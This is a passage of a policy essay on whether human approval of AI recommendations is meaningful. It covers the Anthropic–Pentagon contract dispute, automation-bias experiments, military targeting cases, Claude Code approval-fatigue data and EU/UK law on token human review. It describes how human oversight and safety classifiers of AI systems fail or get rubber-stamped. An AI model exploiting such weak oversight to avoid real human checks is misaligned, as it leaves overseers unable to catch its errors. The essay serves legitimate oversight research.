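On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the judges would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the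 request seems to have become public by early December.

The litigation concerns what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. The September decision was based on procurement law and the Constitution, so it gives little guidance on which weapons count as fully autonomous or how carefully a person must check a target.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon can reasonably object to the clause even if it never intends to do what the clause forbids. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department denied intending to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February it said publicly that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. Critics might ask why it then refused to put that in a contract.

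One answer is that people will disagree about what any restriction covers, and somebody has to settle those disagreements. If a supplier and a commander disagree in the middle of an operation about whether a use is "fully autonomous", the commander can't wait for a court. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to this problem, noting that a disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation abroad had left the department uncertain whether the model would perform as needed. Officers who plan around a tool that then refuses a task could put their own troops in danger, even if the supplier's motives are good.

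The other answer is about who should make such decisions in a democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's view that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, makes the argument more carefully. AFPI's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

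These are good reasons to want clear terms, and to choose a different supplier if the parties can't agree on any, but weaker reasons for the designation, which also restricts what the Pentagon's other contractors may use. Amodei conceded that the department was entitled to pick contractors who shared its vision, and offered to help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. The majority answered that the secretary could prefer a "clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

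### Human involvement and human approval

The Pentagon's assurance and Anthropic's restriction sound alike, but "no human involvement" and "no human approval of each attack" are different thresholds. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley until Friday. A human is involved, because she has chosen the type of target, the place and the period, but nobody approves the drone's attack on a launcher it finds on Thursday. The Pentagon could use this drone and still truthfully say that it doesn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would forbid this use.

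Amodei's definition is stricter than the Pentagon's assurance, but it doesn't require approval of each attack either. The drone selects and engages its own targets, so if nobody supervises it, humans are out of the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. If a supervisor can switch it off, humans are no longer "entirely" out of the loop, even though nobody approves the attack on Thursday's launcher.

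Companies and officials have switched between these thresholds in public statements, sometimes within one document. OpenAI announces a red line against directing autonomous weapons, answers no to a question about powering "autonomous weapons", and later explains that cloud deployment would not permit "fully autonomous weapons". Its contract covers less than any of these statements. Axios summarises Google's position as no AI for autonomous weapons, then quotes a spokesperson who opposes such weapons only "without appropriate human oversight". The reported contract adds "and control" to that phrase. The Pentagon official who wrote in June that a human operator had always been "in the loop" also claimed more than the department's directive requires.

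Accounts of Anthropic's position vary as well. Axios says Anthropic refused to allow the "development" of fully autonomous weapons, but Amodei had offered to help with research that could make them reliable enough to use. The appeals court used the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare", which could cover more or less than fully autonomous weapons.

These shifts may result more from haste and short headlines than from strategy. They still make it easy for both sides to publicly endorse human involvement while disagreeing completely about the drone in the valley. An officer who approves every attack within four seconds satisfies both thresholds.

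## What happens in practice when a person must approve a machine's recommendation?

People who must approve a machine's recommendations often do so in seconds, without opening the supporting evidence. Reporters, investigators and courts have described this in a war, in health insurance and in the repossession of houses. Experiments give some idea of how many errors reviewers miss. It is harder to judge how far the results apply to military targeting, because armies rarely publish their approval logs.

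### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli army used a system called Lavender in the Gaza war to mark people as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why it had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024).

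This check can catch a woman listed by mistake, since the armed groups' fighters are men, but a civilian man who had a fighter's name or old phone would pass. The magazine reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, a figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeated in an opinion column. At that rate, an officer who reviewed sixty nominations a day would see about six wrong ones and stop only those that named women.

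The army disputes the account, saying the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In its reply to the investigation, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination that its officers don't carry out when they are busy. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer's description of their own routine, and the army hasn't published records that would confirm or refute it.

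### Signing in bulk

The figures from health insurance are firmer because they come from a company's own documents. Cigna is a US insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx flags claims where the procedure doesn't match a diagnosis for which Cigna accepts it, and a doctor signs the rejections without having to open the patient's file.

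Nobody can read a claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were probably approving rejections in bulk. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit fifty rejections. The doctors were involved because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

Cigna responds that the technology verifies the coding of common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Part of this response appears in The Hospitalist's account of a lawsuit by two Cigna members. Cigna's point about the stakes is reasonable, and a strike on a house deserves more attention than a bill for a routine test. But patients can still end up paying the bill, and if the doctors' judgement wasn't needed, the company could have made the same decisions without them.

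A congressional committee also asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorization, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't measure PxDx's error rate, because they concern a different kind of decision and patients are more likely to appeal denials that look wrong.

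"Robo-signing" in the US mortgage industry shows that token approval doesn't need sophisticated software. In many states, a lender who wanted to repossess a house had to give the court a sworn statement from someone who had checked the loan records. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, mostly without verifying their contents. That pace leaves about a minute per document in a normal working month. GMAC called the problem procedural and maintained that the underlying facts were accurate. They probably were in most cases, since most of these borrowers had stopped paying. But courts needed the sworn statements to catch the exceptions, and could no longer rely on them for that.

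In 2012 GMAC's parent company and four other large mortgage firms reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Besides requiring employees to read what they signed, the settlement banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste and made the firms check a sample of the sworn statements every quarter. Both measures address why someone signs 10,000 documents a month, which a signature requirement alone does not.

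### A minute to decide

The approvers at Cigna and GMAC could have taken longer if their employers had wanted them to, but crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, may have only seconds to decide. The system tracks and classifies approaching objects, and in its semi-automatic mode a person decides whether to fire. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radar missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

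The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It concluded that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew had fired in self-defence under their rules. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. But the crew would have had to risk being hit by a missile to check the machine's classification, and few people would have done that without a strong reason to doubt it.

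In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that nobody gave an order to fire. A commander ordered the launchers readied against what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and the battery, in automatic mode, launched. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop, while the battery that hit the F/A-18 needed no further approval, but in both cases people had first accepted a wrong classification. A Pentagon advisory panel later called for more operator control over the Patriot.

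In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the ship's combat system had labelled the aircraft with a fighter jet icon, and the crew followed the label despite contrary data. But the Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Deference to a machine can explain why the crew accepted a wrong label, but not why crew members misread a correct altitude. The crew also expected an attack and were fighting Iranian boats at the time.

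### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data, and suggested targets and ways to attack them. Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* how commanders could use Maven together with Claude to generate lists of targets ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

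Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported in March. He also said that AI could reduce processes that took hours or even days to seconds. He was referring to data processing, and doing it faster could in principle give officers more time to check the results, but they have less time if commanders use the speed to attack more targets.

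US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long an officer spent on each, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many people can review them at once. Twenty officers sharing the work evenly around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target. Outsiders can't tell whether the approvals were careful or token without knowing the number of reviewers and seeing their logs.

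Staff numbers may have mattered as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Many of those 2,000 presumably did clerical work, but each had some chance to notice that a file was out of date. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) describes a similar change in command work generally. Machines now collect, compare and interpret much more of the information that people processed by hand in older systems. An approver who hasn't assembled the case for a strike may find it harder to see what is missing from it.

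On the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, and other accounts say most of the dead were children. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base, and the preliminary US inquiry found that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

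It isn't clear that AI had any part in this mistake. Klare writes that, according to the preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. When AP (2026) reconstructed the strike in July, the Pentagon still hadn't formally released its findings. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, using the evidence then available.

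The case is still useful because it shows that more review time may not make up for outdated information. An officer with only the old data could have studied the nomination for twenty minutes and still approved it. A recent satellite image, or one call to someone who knew the area, might have been enough to stop the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that, although AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments.

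Crootof places more blame on the Pentagon's procedures. Under the previous administration, it hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. The current administration eliminated their positions and closed the institutions they worked in. An approver depends on people like these to learn that a building has become a school. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries were mainly using targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If so, an approver who rejects many nominations is working against the system's purpose.

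### What people miss in experiments

Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. For example, an officer makes a commission error by approving a strike on a school that the software labelled a barracks, when a recent photograph on the next screen shows the playground.

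Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people catch an automated aid's mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to steer while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had no aid. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

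The comparison with unaided students rules out the explanation that the gauges were too hard to read. The aid made people worse at checks they could otherwise do. They would not necessarily have done better overall without it, since the aid also helped with events it reported correctly.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found the same problems in experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, appeared mainly when other tasks competed for a person's attention, and practice alone didn't remove it. They attributed the errors partly to attention, because a person can look at the right display without taking in what it shows. So a log showing that an officer opened a photograph doesn't prove that she noticed the playground in it.

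In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and that tendency levelled off among those who knew more.

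A short introductory course might therefore lead approvers to trust the system without teaching them when to doubt it. Horowitz and Kahn didn't test this, because they compared people who already differed in their knowledge and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, who risked nothing by misidentifying an aircraft.

### Checking language models

Language models add a further difficulty because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors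 whose advice was correct, even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output and had no patients waiting.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied a less specialised task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), with 2,784 participants who reviewed AI-generated suggestions. Participants who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. The experiment reproduces on a small scale a common problem at work, where approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form, a reason and perhaps a conversation with a superior. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who were favourable to it.

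The largest published test of approval clicks concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission by default before running many commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

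A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more informative. They evidently do read and refuse requests about things they care about, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with known errors. It paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, and once in each session the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Auto mode, a classifier that Anthropic was proposing as a replacement for the requests, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

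| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, and the testers had behaved the same way, 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

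Anthropic published these results to justify removing the approval step, so it had a reason to present human review unfavourably. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose company's database is at risk may read more carefully. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode ones. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have used each for different work. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

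Many users had already stopped approving individual commands. About half had written rules that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Programmers are entitled to take this risk with their own code, but these figures show how readily people replace a tiresome series of approvals with one general approval given in advance, even when no superior is pressing them to hurry.

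### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments involved approving a real attack. They show that people often accept wrong recommendations when the correct information is available, and that repetition and competing tasks make this worse. We can only infer that officers do the same when they approve strikes. The Patriot inquiry and the testimony about Lavender support that inference, but neither provides an error rate, and applying the 65% or the 13.6% to a targeting cell would be a mistake.

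Officers might do better than the participants. They have more training than students, and most people take more care over a death than over a simulated gauge. Several people, including lawyers, also review some targets. But there are equally good reasons to expect officers to do worse. They may be tired or under fire, their commander may want more targets, and they rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong. An experimenter also knows the correct answer and gives participants access to the evidence for it. In Minab, the data that officers used apparently lacked the evidence that a building was a school.

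A more reliable system can also make human approval less effective. If a system is wrong once in ten nominations, an approver sees mistakes often enough to stay suspicious. If it is wrong once in a thousand, fewer bad nominations reach the approver, but the person may be less likely to notice one after weeks of correct proposals. The total number of wrong strikes can still fall, which would be a good reason to use the model but not to rely on the approver.

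### What improves checking

Accountability can help, depending on what people must answer for. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Being accountable for response time didn't bring the same benefit. If a targeting team reports only how many targets it processed each day, that form of accountability rewards quick approval.

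The results on training are mixed. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that warning people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone, which weakens the case for rules that treat a second signature as a strong safeguard. The second person may assume that the first has already checked. In a small experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience failures of a diagnostic aid. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that it could fail, but still not completely. These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, since training can reduce the bias without eliminating it.

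Workload may be the easiest thing for an organisation to change. In several of the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people monitored an automated system well when they had no other task, but missed many of its failures when they did. An army that wants approvers to catch errors could give them fewer nominations and no second job, so that they have time to question the machine's recommendations. It would then have to accept fewer strikes or pay for more approvers, losing part of the benefit it bought the software for. Analysts also need to know when to question a recommendation, as Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer writing for the Washington Institute, argues.

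### Can a human check make matters worse?

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for instance in courts and welfare offices. He argues that most people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, as the research on automation bias suggests. In his view, the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who makes the final decision. An agency might then adopt a system it would have rejected without the promise of a human check.

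The promise of human approval also shifts blame to the person who approves. If software proposes a strike on a school and an officer approves it in four seconds, her name is on the record, and the people who chose the software and set her quota can describe the strike as her mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. GMAC's signer was in a similar position because his name was on documents that a whole department had produced.

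Green would make an agency show first that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public and its representatives should be able to review both claims before the agency goes ahead. If the oversight doesn't work and the algorithm isn't safe without it, the agency should do without the algorithm rather than remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

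Anthropic gathered evidence of this kind for Claude Code and responded by automating the check. That can be reasonable for software commands, where a classifier outperformed people on recognisably dangerous cases. The approach doesn't transfer easily to weapons, because there is often no agreed answer to score a classifier against. Whether a house is a lawful target depends on facts that may be missing from the data and on a judgement about expected civilian deaths. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that its models weren't reliable enough for them.

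One can object to Green that even a poor check stops some errors, which is a reason to keep the approver but not a reason to permit a system because it has one. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, and those rejections would have been worth having if nothing else had blocked the commands. An approver may also deter misuse by being able to refuse or report an order. Green's demand for evidence is difficult to meet in war, where nobody can stage a controlled trial with real strikes, but exercises with planted errors could show whether officers notice mistakes at their actual working pace.

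## How do data protection and AI laws exclude token human involvement?

Civilian law faced the problem of token human approval years before AI laboratories negotiated weapons clauses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. For example, a website might refuse a loan without anyone looking at the application. The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the restriction by employing one clerk to click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it.

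### The clerk who doesn't count

The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, ruled out token human involvement before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

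A bank may have a clerk click to approve automated decisions, but her click doesn't change how data protection law classifies them. The bank can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. Under most definitions of autonomous weapons, however, a similar click could change how a weapon is classified.

Requiring only authority and competence would not exclude every token approver. A trained officer who may refuse any strike has both, even if she gets four seconds to review each nominated target. She fails the working party's standard because nobody can consider all the relevant data in that time.

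Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in a 2019 blog post that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they really assessed its output (summarised in Data Protection Report, 2019). It also said that employers shouldn't penalise reviewers for overriding the system. Routine agreement can mean that the software is good, so it makes sense to ask for proof of assessment rather than a quota of disagreements.

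### When the score is already the decision

A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the actual decisions.

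The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If the score counted only as preparation, the judges reasoned, there would be "a risk of circumventing Article 22". SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The scoring must therefore fall under one of the Article 22 exceptions, and the judges left the German court to check whether national law provided one.

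Under this reasoning, a loan officer could spend an hour on each file and the score would still count as the decision if the refusal almost always followed from it. The conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders often overrode it, and the Court of Justice gave no percentage for "strongly".

A company that sells targeting software could argue, much as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies nominations and officers decide. Under the court's reasoning, each nomination would count as the decision if officers approved nearly all of them. An inspector could check this from the approval logs without guessing what officers were thinking. But the approval rate is a crude measure, because a customer could lower it by having the software add obviously bad nominations for officers to reject.

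### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it issued three linked rulings on drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber explained that software flagged the suspected fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output.

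According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention, noting that the two employees had to agree. The appeal court overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. In a passage quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court Chambers, it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based risk team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver lost on this point because an interview with Uber before the deactivation made real human involvement plausible enough.

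Uber had to show that the employees in Kraków had investigated each case, and neither a description of the procedure nor two signatures was enough. The employees may have investigated every case, and the court did not establish that they were careless. The interview was better evidence because it could bring in facts that the software lacked, though a company could presumably hold one and ignore the answers.

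The other two rulings dealt mainly with requests for information. The Ola drivers, for example, asked to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. The court largely granted the requests and held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. For solely automated decisions, the companies had to disclose the factors and their general weight in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

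But the court limited this right to an explanation to decisions without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision and an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. The limit gives companies a second reason to put a person at the end of the process, because doing so can exempt them from the duty to explain as well as from the ban.

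Enforcement has been slow. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically. That case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

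The regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations, so the fine does little to clarify how much a reviewer must do. Uber plans to appeal, and told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

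Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", which puts the regulators' reading into statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

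The consequences of failing the test became milder at the same time. On 5 February 2026, British law moved from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, according to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs people, lets them object, and lets them get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

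A British company can usually admit that it has no human reviewer, so it has less reason to invent one than a customer whose contract bans autonomous use altogether.

The act also lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. They could use this power either to exclude new forms of rubber-stamping or to permit them.

The act doesn't define "meaningful", but the regulator has proposed criteria. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the abbreviation stands for automated decision-making) expects a reviewer to:

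- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

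The ICO does not count people who only designed a system as involved in its decisions, because they finished their work long before any decision about a particular person and could not alter the outcome. For weapons, the United States and Israel do count design work as human involvement, which is reasonable for a ship's missile-defence gun. But the ICO can be strict because a British company that fails its test may usually keep using the system with safeguards.

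A related distinction matters when a person approves parameters rather than individual decisions. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's. But if a system evaluates someone's rental history and behaviour and concludes that they are a risk, the system has made the decision. By analogy, a commander who authorises attacks on "rocket launchers in this valley until Friday" has set a rule, but the software still has to judge whether a long object under a tarpaulin is a launcher, which is closer to evaluating a tenant than to rejecting a card.

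ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, also compares the test with what employers do when they use software to score job applicants. Most of the employers it examined thought the software only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested that the software did more than that. In one case study, the software marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications, opens some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

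The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, although a human clicked on each one. A successful applicant in the same round may have had a proper review. Similarly, an army could show an inspector a well-documented approval of a strike on a commander while its officers approve nominations of ordinary fighters at a glance.

Parliament wrote a much weaker test for Britain's intelligence services in the same act. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A person who clicks "approve" after four seconds is enough to avoid that label, and arguably so is an approval button that nobody presses. The two tests are a few paragraphs apart, which strongly suggests that lawmakers can distinguish real involvement from the mere opportunity for it.

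Under a different exemption, the police may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. This later review can correct a wrong entry on a watchlist, but it can't undo a military strike.

### Oversight by design in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system before anyone makes a decision with it. It classes many systems as high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, so adding a human approver doesn't normally change a system's classification. The Act makes an exception for systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence decisions. A supplier might try to claim this exception for ranking software. The exception never covers systems that profile people.

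Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

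Awareness is probably the weakest of these requirements, because warnings about automation bias prevented only some of the errors in the experiments. Like the Pentagon's "designed to allow" standard, Article 14 lets a system comply even if its users never use the override. The duty on the user organisation goes further, but it concerns who the overseers are and sets no minimum time for each decision.

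The most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, for example software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

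These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed moving the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a laboratory can't yet assume that its European customers have such oversight in place.

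The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. An army that uses a model to rank targets will therefore not have to follow Article 14, although a bank that uses the same model to score borrowers will. The GDPR also does not cover national security. A laboratory that wants these standards to apply to targeting has to write them into its own terms of use.

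### What a usage policy could borrow

Much of the wording would work in a contract, whether or not European law applies, because two parties can agree to any definition they like. A laboratory could copy the working party's central idea and treat a system as autonomous whenever the human involvement is only token. It could also require the approver to have the authority and competence to refuse, and to consider the relevant data for each decision before it takes effect. The Uber ruling suggests putting the burden of proof on the customer, who controls the records. The SCHUFA judgment suggests a clause that covers software whose recommendations people nearly always follow, even if the supplier calls it decision support.

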